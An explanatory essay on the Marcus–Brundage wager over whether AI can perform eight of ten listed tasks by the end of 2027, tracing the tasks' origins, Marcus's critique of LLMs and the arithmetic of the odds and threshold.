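# The Marcus–Brundage bet on what AI can do by the end of 2027

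## The bet in outline

The Marcus–Brundage bet is a public wager on what artificial intelligence will be able to do by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024, published it in Marcus's Substack newsletter on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the deadline, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Marcus wins and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The two men will agree on a panel of judges to decide which tasks AI can do. The terms of the bet are the published text, its footnotes and the amendments Marcus and Brundage have made since.

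### The ten tasks

In short paraphrase, and in the order of the published list, an AI system has to:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer the same sort of questions, including about things that the text leaves unsaid but an ordinary reader would grasp.
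3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in the world of that game.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably produce bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or in conversation with a non-expert. Gluing existing libraries together does not count.
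7. Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-level screenplays, again with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
10. Take proofs from the mathematical literature and turn them into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage sort the ten tasks into three groups. Tasks 1 to 4 are things one might expect of ordinary adults, Tasks 5 and 6 need the abilities of human experts, and Tasks 7 to 10 are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The grouping is rough. Task 3 is in the first group, but most adults would now fail it because a later amendment added the standard of *New York Times* obituaries, which professionals write.

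### Some vocabulary

The AI systems at issue in arguments about this list use deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In his December 2024 essay *Time's Up for AI Policy*, Brundage describes such a network as basically a lot of numbers that serve as knobs. Training turns the knobs a little each time the network gets something right or wrong. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained this way to predict text. It goes through a great deal of writing from the internet, guessing the next word or part of a word at each step, and in the process it learns grammar, facts, style and some ability to reason. Developers then usually train it further, on feedback from people or other AI systems, to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this method.

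A model that has learned to produce likely text can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. People usually call it hallucination when an AI system presents a false statement or an invented source as fact, although Marcus argues in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that "confabulation" would be more accurate. Tasks 1, 3 and 5 of the bet explicitly forbid hallucinations, but Task 3 excludes only "obvious" ones, while in Task 5 a single made-up case disqualifies the brief.

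People usually use a model through a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a suitable one, a model that has written a program can run it, read the error message and try again, and a model drafting a legal brief can check whether a case exists. The same LLM may therefore fail a task in a chat window but pass it in a good harness. The bet's terms allow some tailoring of a system to a task, which presumably covers harnesses, but they don't allow ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks.

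That last condition is there because the bet is about generality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with flexibility, generality and reliability comparable to human intelligence, though definitions differ. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, defined it more briefly as AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence. Brundage is warier of the term. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he called AGI "an overloaded phrase" that suggests a yes-or-no threshold, whereas he sees a matter of degree.

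Marcus and Brundage nevertheless agreed that eight successes out of ten would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "G" in AGI. They did not agree that seven successes would be evidence against generality, and it is hard to see why they should have. A reader commenting under their post objected that Tasks 7, 8 and 9 require substantially more than AGI, since hardly any human can do them. That seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it means that Marcus could win the bet even if most people would say that AGI had arrived.

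### The bettors

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, came to AI from the study of the human mind. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber acquired. He traces his criticism of neural networks back to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He says they are weak at compositionality (handling new combinations of familiar parts), factual accuracy and reasoning. In 2022 he predicted that "scaling" LLMs, making them bigger and feeding them more data, would eventually stop producing worthwhile gains. Marcus's *Sitemap* (2024), the index of his newsletter for that year, lists a post called "Breaking news: Scaling will never get us to AGI" and another arguing that the future of AI is neurosymbolic. Neurosymbolic AI, the approach he favours, combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

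By the end of 2024, Marcus thought his seven core predictions for the year had all proved more or less correct, with a possible qualification because of a new OpenAI model. He also admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had kept putting large sums into OpenAI. He was grading his own predictions, which is a good reason to prefer a bet with outside judges to another list of predictions.

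Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI. He had a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology from Arizona State University, and had worked at the US Department of Energy and held a postdoctoral post at Oxford. At OpenAI he started as a research scientist on the policy team, later headed policy research, and finally became Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. When he left, he said that neither was ready, and that no other leading laboratory was either. His reasons for leaving included wanting more freedom to publish and wanting to be less biased. He also noted that people often dismiss claims of rapid progress as hype when they come from inside the industry.

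The same essay helps to explain why a policy researcher would bet on AI capabilities. Brundage had once told effective altruists that forecasting AI was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many sensible policies do not depend on exact dates. He changed his mind because he came to think that most policymakers will not act unless they see the matter as urgent, so someone has to make a credible case that it is.

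Brundage wrote that AI exceeding human performance in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" to arrive within the next few years, and that getting there would take a great deal of hard work and computing power but no major new paradigm. He granted that he had no airtight argument. His main reason was that AI systems can outperform humans at any well-defined task with enough trial and error. Even if he is right about this, he may not win the bet, because it's not obvious how many of the ten tasks are well defined. A computer can check thousands of attempted formal proofs a day, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a novel is Pulitzer-level.

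Marcus expects AI to overcome its weaknesses someday. He and Brundage disagree about how soon that will happen and whether present methods will be enough. The bet tests only the timing, because its terms don't restrict how a winning system works. If a neurosymbolic system performed eight of the tasks in 2027, Marcus would lose the bet but could fairly claim to have been right about the technology.

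Marcus and Brundage attached a note to the bet saying that neither was taking a position on whether he wants AGI, or wants it quickly. Brundage thinks very rapid progress is the default but isn't sure that pace is ideal, and he wants "brakes" in place. Marcus also worries about rapid progress unless it comes with major progress on aligning AI with human values.

### How the bet came about

Marcus had challenged AI optimists to bets before. In 2022, he and the writer Vivek Wadhwa made their $500,000 challenge to Elon Musk. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI smarter than any single human would arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus disputed this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the wager to $10 million. The ten tasks in the bet with Brundage come from lists that Marcus drew up for earlier proposed bets.

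The two men published their terms shortly after OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model it had not yet released. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024), in *OpenAI’s Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?*, reported that o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to test genuine intelligence, compared with 85 percent for humans. They thought the result overturned the claim that the leading laboratories had hit a plateau. Brundage published his "almost certain" forecast on the day OpenAI announced o3, and wrote that the model made it clear that superhuman coding and mathematics were coming much sooner than many had expected.

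Marcus responded to the demonstration a day later in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect in 2025*. He wrote that he was not saying AGI would never come, but that many basic problems remained unsolved and nobody should take a demo seriously until outsiders could examine the finished product. This was a reasonable point about o3, and it also applies to the bet, because a company's announcement that its model can do one of the ten tasks is weaker evidence than an independent trial.

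The wording went through more than one version before publication. A reader pointed out that Manifold, a website where people trade on predictions, already had a market on the bet. A reply under Marcus and Brundage's post explained that the market was based on earlier versions of the discussion and that the Substack text was final. If an early forecast lists different tasks, the Substack list is therefore the one that applies. The Substack text has itself changed since, with the clarification of Task 3 and an amendment that softened Task 10 after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it.

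The day after the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved by then. His test was somewhat harder than the bet's because he required a single system, while the bet allows several as long as there isn't a separate one for every task.

### Strict and lenient readings

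Two people can watch an AI system do the same work and disagree about whether it has performed a task. Suppose the system writes a useful 12,000-line program and a tester finds one small bug. On a strict reading, the work must satisfy every word of the task's description, including "reliably" and "bug-free", so the program fails Task 6. On a lenient reading, the system only has to do what a competent human in that role usually achieves. The program then passes, because competent programmers routinely hand over code with small bugs.

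The lenient reading helps an AI system less in Tasks 7 to 9, where the terms set a quality threshold by comparing its work with that of a Pulitzer-level author or a Nobel-level scientist. A judge can be lenient about how often a system succeeds or how much help it had, but a merely competent novel still doesn't meet that threshold.

Readers noticed the looseness, and one complained under the post that the bet was open to cherry-picking, because a system might produce a single legal brief without hallucinations by fluke. Another asked what an AI should do with a film whose viewers still disagree after seeing it five or six times. One of the bettors replied that they were not expecting machines to be magic, and that if he were a judge, a great answer would be "hard to say", with some considerations in each direction. His reply leans towards lenient judging, at least for Task 1, but it does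 not bind the judges, who have broad discretion.

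## How the ten tasks were chosen

The tasks are awkwardly worded largely because Marcus wrote them for other wagers, with a different opponent and different deadlines in mind. The idea behind Task 1 is ten years older than the bet.

### From a film test to five tasks for Musk

In 2014, newspapers reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether that partner is a person or a machine. The program posed as a Ukrainian teenager and used jokes to dodge questions it couldn't answer. Marcus later gave an example in Scientific American. When asked how many legs a millipede has, the program replied just two, but that Chernobyl mutants may have up to five.

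Marcus thought the Turing test rewarded evasion. In a blog post for the *New Yorker* he proposed replacing it with a "comprehension challenge", in which a program would watch any television programme or YouTube video and answer questions about the content. He wanted the material to be new, and Vice's *Forget the Turing test we need a Turing championship* quotes his example of films or books that nobody has yet summarised on the web. Task 1 draws on this idea. The film must be "previously unseen", and the system must watch it "without reading reviews", since it could otherwise repeat what a critic understood.

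Someone must also decide which questions to ask. Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, argued that an ideal test should cover everything people would expect other people to learn or infer from a story. They designed a three-player game that members of the public would play repeatedly to generate questions and supported answers. The bet has no such procedure. Marcus and Brundage give a few sample questions about characters, conflicts and plot twists, and the judges will have to come up with the rest.

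The next group of tasks dates from May 2022, when Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. A day later Marcus published *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter that ended with the offer of a $100,000 bet. He complained that the term AGI was too vague to bet on. So he supplied a definition, much like the one given earlier, and five tasks to make it concrete. He had adapted the tasks from something that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written for someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2029, he predicted, AI would not be able to:

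- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert;
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

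Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these. Marcus reasoned that nobody could call AI general if it managed only one or two.

Wadhwa matched the stake, other experts joined in, and within days the pool had reached $500,000. According to Wadhwa and Marcus, Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the wager on his website, next to an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Marcus also said that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was happy with the definition of AGI. Musk had not answered a week after the letter.

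### Fourteen more tasks in 2024

Marcus wrote his second list in April 2024, in reply to Musk's much stronger claim about the end of 2025. He had first offered to bet Musk $1 million that the claim was wrong, and Hankejh then raised the stake. A few days later, Marcus admitted in an essay that in Musk's place he wouldn't take the bet either. He took Musk to be claiming that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. One counterexample would refute that, and Marcus thought there might be thousands or even millions.

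He listed eleven things that ordinary people do and that he seriously doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025. Seven need a body: driving in an unfamiliar place, driving off-road without maps, riding a mountain bike along forest trails, cleaning strangers' homes, making coffee or breakfast in a random kitchen, babysitting, and looking after elderly or infirm people. The other four became Tasks 1, 3, 4 and 5. He sorted the list loosely, counting writing persuasive legal briefs as something ordinary people do. He then added three things that some of the most skilled people do "at least occasionally", which became Tasks 7 to 9.

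Although the bet is about general intelligence, it includes Pulitzer-level books and Nobel-level discoveries because the essay targeted Musk's claim, which covered the most brilliant people alive. It was fair to test that claim against what such people do. Brundage's forecast that AI would soon exceed human performance in nearly every cognitive domain is almost as strong, so the prize-level tasks are a reasonable test of his view too.

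### What the bettors kept, dropped and changed

| Task | May 2022 letter | April 2024 essay | Changes in the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New film | Yes | Yes | Merges the two versions; adds "without reading reviews" and questions about how characters change |
| 2. New novel | Yes | No | Adds "new mainstream" and "without reading reviews"; asks for inferences that would be clear to ordinary people |
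| 3. Biographies and obituaries | No | Yes | Adds "brief" and, in a later amendment, the *New York Times* standard |
| 4. New video game | No | Yes | None |
| 5. Legal briefs | No | Yes | Same wording, but now in the group of expert tasks |
| 6. 10,000 lines of code | Yes | No | None |
| 7. Pulitzer-level books | No | Yes | Adds "with little or no human involvement" |
| 8. Oscar-level screenplays | No | Yes | Adds "with little or no human involvement" |
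| 9. Nobel-level discoveries | No | Yes | Adds "with little or no human involvement" |
| 10. Proofs in checkable form | Yes | No | Same wording, but a later footnote narrows the choice of proofs |

The two lists have nineteen entries between them. Eight need physical action, counting the 2022 cooking task and the 2024 breakfast task separately. Two of the other eleven are versions of the film task, which leaves ten distinct tasks. Marcus and Brundage therefore seem to have kept every task that doesn't need physical action. Neither man picked tasks to favour his side, beyond any advantage the rule itself gave him.

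Marcus and Brundage explained that they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. The hardware point is a good one, because an AI system might know how to make an omelette and still fail because nobody had built a good enough hand. A reader raised this objection to the cooking task in 2022, in the comments on Marcus's letter. Another reader there thought that intelligence requires a body, because every known natural intelligence has one. Anyone who agrees will think that the rule excluded the most important tasks.

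The bet's text dates its two sources to 2023 and 2024. The 2023 date is almost certainly a mistake, since the code and proof tasks match the 2022 letter word for word and *Fortune* published all five tasks on 3 June 2022. The mistake obscures the fact that Marcus and Davis wrote their tasks before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

The conditions for winning changed more than the tasks did. Musk needed three successes out of five by 2029, and could have won even if AI failed the cooking task. Brundage needs eight out of ten by the end of 2027, so AI must complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks. He has three years, while Musk had about seven. Forecasters had also come to regard the older challenge as easy. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96 percent chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks on the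 2022 list before 2030, with 99 percent for the novel task and 90 percent for the proof task.

The most important phrase that Marcus and Brundage added is "with little or no human involvement". Without it, a prize-winning novel could count as a success for Brundage even if its human author had only used a chatbot for research. They also left out the remark that the most skilled people manage such things "at least occasionally". Hardly anyone wins two Nobel Prizes, so a judge who knows where Task 9 came from has good reason to accept one discovery rather than require several.

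### Marcus's critique and the words of the terms

Marcus is a "noted AI skeptic" in an early copy of his post with Brundage and a "noted skeptic of generative AI" in the current text. The second description is more accurate because he objects to a particular way of building AI. Several phrases in the ten tasks correspond to parts of that objection.

In his 2022 letter, Marcus wrote at greatest length about rare cases. Deep learning systems learn from examples. They handle everyday situations well because they have seen enormous numbers of them, and this makes them look more capable than they are. Each unusual situation supplies few examples, and there are too many kinds for anyone to collect data on them all. People cope by reasoning from incomplete information. A driver who sees a strange object on the road can work out roughly what it is and how it might have got there. Marcus thought that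 current systems could not do this because they relied on memorised data. His favourite example was the self-driving car, which worked very well in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled in snow. A few weeks before he wrote, a Tesla using its "summon" feature had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. He thought nobody had a robust solution, though he didn't consider the problem unsolvable.

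This worry fits the wording of Task 1 ("previously unseen"), Task 2 ("new"), Task 4 ("almost any") and Task 10 ("arbitrary"), which lets a judge choose material that the developers haven't prepared for. The physical tasks would have been a much harder test of this. Marcus had asked for driving in a novel location with hand-lettered signs, for unfamiliar houses and for random kitchens, but these requirements disappeared along with those tasks. Mainstream films resemble one another, so a film that came out last week is unseen but isn't a rare case in the way that a parked jet is for a Tesla.

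The *Fortune* article is mainly about reliability. In it, Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that AI was nowhere near as reliable, dependable and coherent as it needed to be. Marcus gave his explanation in his letter. Engineers can debug ordinary software by reasoning through what the program is doing and eliminating possible causes one by one. Nobody understands a neural network well enough for that, so developers collect more data, add more layers, retrain and test again. Fixing one fault may create another, which Marcus compared to a giant game of whack-a-mole. He made the case again in 2025, writing in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* that research by Apple had all but demolished the idea that LLMs, including the newer ones designed for reasoning, can reason reliably.

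Tasks 2 and 6 both use the word "reliably", and Task 6 adds the stricter "bug-free". That wording goes beyond Marcus's definition of AGI, which requires only reliability comparable to a human's. A judge who applied that definition to Task 6 would therefore adopt the lenient reading.

Marcus says he first anticipated hallucinations in large neural networks in 2001, and he reminded readers of this below his 2024 offer to Musk. His critique matches the terms most closely on this point, because Tasks 1, 3 and 5 explicitly rule out hallucinations. Still, a harness that checks every citation could satisfy Task 5 without making the model itself any less prone to hallucinate. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post expected most of the tasks to remain out of reach but thought Tasks 3 and 5 might be achieved this way, with a "reality interrogation wrapper" that catches an LLM's errors before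 the user sees them.

Marcus thinks all these faults arise because LLMs lack an explicit model of the world, something like a record of what exists, who wants what and what causes what, which the system can consult and update. The terms don't mention such a model. They come closest in Task 1's questions about how the characters' motives changed, Task 2's requirement to go "beyond the literal text", and Task 4's original puzzles, which a player can solve only by working out the rules of an invented world. A system with a good explicit model should do well on these, but a system with something vaguer might also do well, and the judges would see the same answers from both.

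The rule against ten completely separate systems reflects Marcus's view that intelligence has many different parts. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning was decent at recognising objects but not nearly as good at planning or understanding language. Quoting his own article from 2018, he called it one tool among many, a power screwdriver and not a "universal solvent". Building a separate system for each task would avoid the problem of combining the tools. Marcus had set a stricter rule in June 2024, when he added a note to the letter requiring a single system to do all three of the tasks Musk needed. The bet with Brundage is looser, although the judges may also rule on how general the systems are.

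The ban on gluing libraries together is harder to explain. A library is a collection of code that other programmers have written and tested, so a system that only combines libraries gets most of its reliability from their work. The ban therefore fits Marcus's suspicion that AI systems reproduce what they have already seen. It fits less well with neurosymbolic AI, the remedy he proposes, because a system that calls trusted, rule-based code at the right moment is close to what he means by that term.

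### Too hard for AGI, or too friendly to LLMs?

Before the bet, readers of the 2022 letter had objected that Marcus could win even after AGI had arrived. One asked whether the 10,000 lines of code had to be right the first time, without testing or fixes. That reader was fairly sure that no living programmer could do this, so an AI system far better than any programmer might also fail. Another wondered whether an average person could manage three of the five tasks. Removing the cooking task dealt with the part of the objection that concerned robots, but Marcus and Brundage kept the coding task unchanged and added the three prize-level tasks.

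The objection limits what a Marcus victory would mean, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that eight successes would provide. The wording of the coding task doesn't forbid testing and debugging before the system submits its program, so a judge can give the system the same chances as a human programmer.

A reader of the 2024 post made the opposite complaint, that the tasks were "overly tainted by the LLM era" because they were things the big AI companies wished their LLMs could do. This reader expected the first real AGI to be a somewhat alien intelligence with its own abilities. They suggested telling the system in ordinary language that an answer was wrong and why, then seeing whether it could answer a whole new class of questions. Someone who worked in IT support proposed having AI do everything the IT staff do for a month without human help.

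The age of the tasks partly answers this. Marcus proposed the film test years before the first LLMs, and the novel, code and proof tasks are older than ChatGPT, so he and Davis can hardly have copied them from the goals of companies that sell chatbots. Some of the tasks may still have turned out to suit LLMs. A self-published novelist who commented on the 2022 letter thought it fairly likely that AI would understand films and novels by 2029, while code and proofs seemed much harder. A later commenter thought Google's Gemini 1.5 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude had already accomplished the film and novel tasks. These comments suggest that predicting AI would fail the first two tasks stopped looking safe quite early, though neither comment is a test result.

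The complaint is stronger against the selection than against the individual tasks. A system can do everything on the final list using only a computer, and LLM companies have concentrated their efforts on that kind of work. Dropping the physical tasks removed some of Marcus's safest predictions. At the start of 2026, he still expected humanoid domestic robots to be "all demo and very little product" that year, as he wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. If cooking, cleaning and childcare had stayed on the list, Brundage would also have needed a breakthrough in robotics. The list also contains little of what the two readers wanted. Task 4 is the only one that explicitly requires a system to learn something, and it allows minutes or hours for this, so none of the ten tests whether AI can improve at a job through weeks of correction.

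### Results and mechanism

One reader of the bet rejected the whole approach, arguing that observable behaviour was much less convincing than a look inside the system at how it represents the physical world, reasons about it and searches for solutions. Companies have a financial motive to beat whatever test people publish, so Goodhart's Law applies: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Someone else asked how we recognise each other as intelligent by that standard.

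Marcus's disagreement with his opponents is also partly about how AI systems work internally. This came up in a 2022 argument with the blogger Scott Alexander. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle Alexander saw, in which someone releases an impressive AI system, then someone else, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. Alexander had pointed out that newer models soon fixed most of the errors on Marcus's earlier lists. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up. But he saw no reason to think that "the underlying problem", the systems' lack of models of the world, had gone away.

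The judges of the bet will count successes, so they will measure capability, which Alexander was talking about, and can ignore Marcus's point about architecture. Marcus could lose to a neurosymbolic system and still be right about architecture. Brundage would also win if an LLM did eight tasks without tools, but that result would cast serious doubt on Marcus's architectural claim. We would learn just as little about mechanism if Marcus won. AI might fall short of a Pulitzer-level novel because it lacks taste or because three years was too short, and neither reason has much to do with symbols.

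Testing a claim about mechanism requires comparing systems that differ in mechanism. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus discussed one such experiment, which used a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece while following rules about order. The researchers compared a hybrid, in which a neural network recognised patterns and a symbolic planner chose the moves, with two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that control a robot from images and instructions. On the three-block puzzle, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the better neural model 34 percent. On a four-block version that was new to all three systems, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and both neural models failed completely. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

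That is evidence for Marcus's claim about novelty, but the puzzle suits symbolic planning unusually well, so it would be rash to generalise from it to novels or legal briefs. The judges could similarly run a winning model with and without its tools. The comparison would be relevant to the underlying dispute, but it wouldn't change who wins the bet.

### How Marcus puts the critique in 2026

Marcus began 2026 with much the same complaints. In his predictions for the year, he wrote that LLMs still weren't reliable, that GPT-5 hadn't solved hallucinations, and that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage, and that perhaps none had solved any. He did this scoring himself, before the 2026 models appeared.

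In a lecture posted online in March 2026 and reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators". He said that scaling laws, the pattern in which larger models trained on more data perform better, are only empirical observations and can stop holding. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) also argued against the view that "scaling is all you need" and pointed to persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. They described neurosymbolic AI as a "broad church" with many possible designs.

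During the spring, Marcus began to spend more time explaining why some AI systems worked so well. On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak contained the harness but not the model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus noted that an important part of the code was a set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a loop that follows a fixed procedure. He wrote that the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once. He concluded that Claude Code owed its superiority to being neurosymbolic, not to scaling. He also applied the label to AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, to the mathematical system AlphaProof, and to Code Interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run programs.

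When someone asked in May why he regarded the laboratories' use of harnesses as a failure, Marcus (2026) replied on X that he saw it as "absolute vindication". By November he was accusing the companies of hiding it. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) describes an interview in which he said that everyone now surrounds language models with conventional programming but nobody wants to admit it. He blamed the egos of people who had staked everything on neural networks, and said that a simple story also makes it easier to raise money.

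Marcus already held this position in 2018, when he wrote an article that proposed keeping deep learning and adding other tools to it. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* starts from the premise that neural networks and symbolic systems have complementary strengths and weaknesses. But "neurosymbolic" has become a broad label. If it includes a model plus a program that runs the model's code, nearly every system that could win the bet for Brundage will qualify, and it becomes hard to say what result in 2027 would count against Marcus.

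A modern harness also differs from the symbolic AI of the 1980s, as the Infobae columnist points out. The old expert systems stored a specialist's knowledge in hand-written rules. In a system like Claude Code, the knowledge comes from the neural network, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without any knowledge of the subject. The column cites an estimate by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London that 98.4 percent of the leaked code is infrastructure around a simple cycle, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. That percentage is a share of the lines of code and doesn't measure how much the infrastructure contributes to performance.

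Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view from Marcus. In February 2026 he restated a hypothesis he had formed in 2017, that ingenious new methods matter much less than computing power, data and the amount of training. Claude Code doesn't show who is right, because its users get a strong model and an elaborate harness together. Someone would have to test a much weaker model in the same harness, and the same model in a much simpler harness, and see which change reduced performance more. Until then, Marcus's claim that Claude Code's improvement didn't come from scaling is a plausible guess.

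The new emphasis weakens one of Marcus's reasons for expecting to win. In 2022 he told Musk that the field would have to move past its heavy dependence on techniques like deep learning to reach AGI by the end of the decade. If using harnesses counts as moving past it, the field has already done so, and Marcus has to rely on the short deadline and the difficulty of the particular tasks.

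## The odds, the threshold of eight and the forecasts

Besides the short deadline and the hard tasks, Marcus has the advantage of 10 to 1 odds and a threshold that makes Brundage lose even if AI succeeds at seven tasks. Several people thought at the time that Brundage had been far too generous in agreeing to these terms. It helps to assess the odds and the threshold separately.

### What the stakes reveal

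Brundage is risking $20,000 to gain $2,000. Let p be the probability that AI can do at least eight of the tasks. On average, Brundage gains $2,000 × p and loses $20,000 × (1 − p). He breaks even when p is 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. At 90 percent, he would expect to lose $200.

Marcus also breaks even at 91 percent, but he expects to gain only if p is below that. Someone who gave Brundage an 80 percent chance would expect to come out $2,400 ahead by taking Marcus's side, and someone who gave him a 5 percent chance would expect to come out $18,900 ahead. Both would accept the same terms, so Marcus's acceptance shows only that he puts the chance of eight successes below 91 percent.

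The 10 to 1 odds are easy to misread, because at a racecourse a horse at 10 to 1 will probably lose. Marcus and Brundage later added an update explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's "strong confidence" and don't indicate any lack of confidence on Marcus's part. They advised readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds at all.

The two men also pledged to donate whoever wins. Brundage will give $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, so charities will receive $22,000 and the result decides only who picks them. They said they made the bet to contribute concrete predictions to public discussion, not for financial gain.

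The pledge also makes Brundage's beliefs harder to infer. Suppose he would have given $20,000 to his favourite charity anyway, he thinks a dollar does half as much good at the charity Marcus would pick, and Marcus would otherwise have kept his $2,000. If Brundage wins, his favourite charity gets $22,000. If he loses, Marcus's charity gets $22,000, which Brundage values as much as $11,000 to his own. On those assumptions, betting is better than staying out if his chance of winning exceeds about 82 percent. He might accept an even lower chance to put a clear forecast on record. So 91 percent is a sensible guess at his minimum confidence in December 2024, but nobody can deduce it from the terms.

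The bet would have been more informative if both men had published a probability alongside the stakes. Remmelt and a different Marcus (not Gary) did this for another wager in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt gave himself roughly a one-in-four chance of winning, while his opponent put Remmelt's chance at about 4 percent. Without such figures for the Marcus–Brundage bet, the gap between the two men's estimates could be a few percentage points or ninety.

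### What eight out of ten requires

Start with the simplest case, in which all ten tasks are equally likely to succeed and are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others. If each task has probability q, the chance of at least eight successes is

q¹⁰ + 10q⁹(1 − q) + 45q⁸(1 − q)².

The three terms are the chances of exactly ten, nine and eight successes. The 10 and the 45 count the ways to choose which one or which two tasks fail. The total reaches the break-even point of 91 percent when q is about 89 percent. If q is 80 percent, Brundage has a 68 percent chance of winning, and if q is 70 percent, his chance is only 38 percent.

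Most people would not consider the tasks equally likely, though. They would give AI a much better chance of answering questions about a novel than of writing one that deserves a Pulitzer. If AI manages Tasks 1 to 6, Brundage still needs two of the remaining four. Task 10, the proofs, is the obvious candidate for one, and the other has to come from the three prize-level tasks.

Even if AI were certain to complete the other seven tasks, the eighth success would be a serious obstacle at these odds. Brundage would then lose only if all three prize-level tasks failed. To keep the chance of that down to 9 percent, each of the three needs about a 55 percent chance of success, because 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.09. So someone taking Brundage's side should think AI is more likely than not to reach each of the three quality thresholds within three years.

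An illustration with less extreme numbers shows how the parts combine. These probabilities are invented for the arithmetic and are not estimates:

| Tasks | Assumed chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6, each | 95% |
| 7, books | 40% |
| 8, screenplays | 40% |
| 9, discoveries | 30% |
| 10, proofs | 90% |

Most people would call this an optimistic view of AI. The expected number of successes is 7.7, and the chance of at least eight is about 58 percent if the tasks are independent. At that probability, someone taking Brundage's side should expect to lose about $7,200. A fair stake against Marcus's $2,000 would be about $2,800.

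Even if AI has a 95 percent chance of passing each of Tasks 1 to 6, there is a 26 percent chance that it fails at least one. If it fails exactly one and succeeds at the proofs, Brundage needs two prize-level successes instead of one, and his chance of winning falls from 75 percent to 30 percent. A dispute over whether a program with one small bug passes Task 6 could therefore matter as much as a dispute over a novel.

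If the threshold had been seven, odds of 10 to 1 would have been almost fair, because on the same invented figures the chance of at least seven successes is 89 percent. The chance of at least six is 98 percent. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post asked to join Marcus's side and said he would even accept a threshold of seven or six. AI can reach six without completing any of the prize-caliber tasks, so to want that side at six, he must have been much more pessimistic than these figures about the supposedly ordinary ones.

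Scott Alexander, who had argued with Marcus in 2022, agreed with others that Brundage had accepted terms too favourable to Marcus. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), he wrote that Marcus's public statements all sounded to him like claims that modern AI is mostly hype and does nothing like thinking, but the bet was about Nobel-level discoveries and Pulitzer-level books. He didn't blame Marcus for taking the best terms he could find. He worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 without quite writing the Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. Alexander thought that, by most people's estimates, such a discovery would put AI progress at about the 95th percentile for speed.

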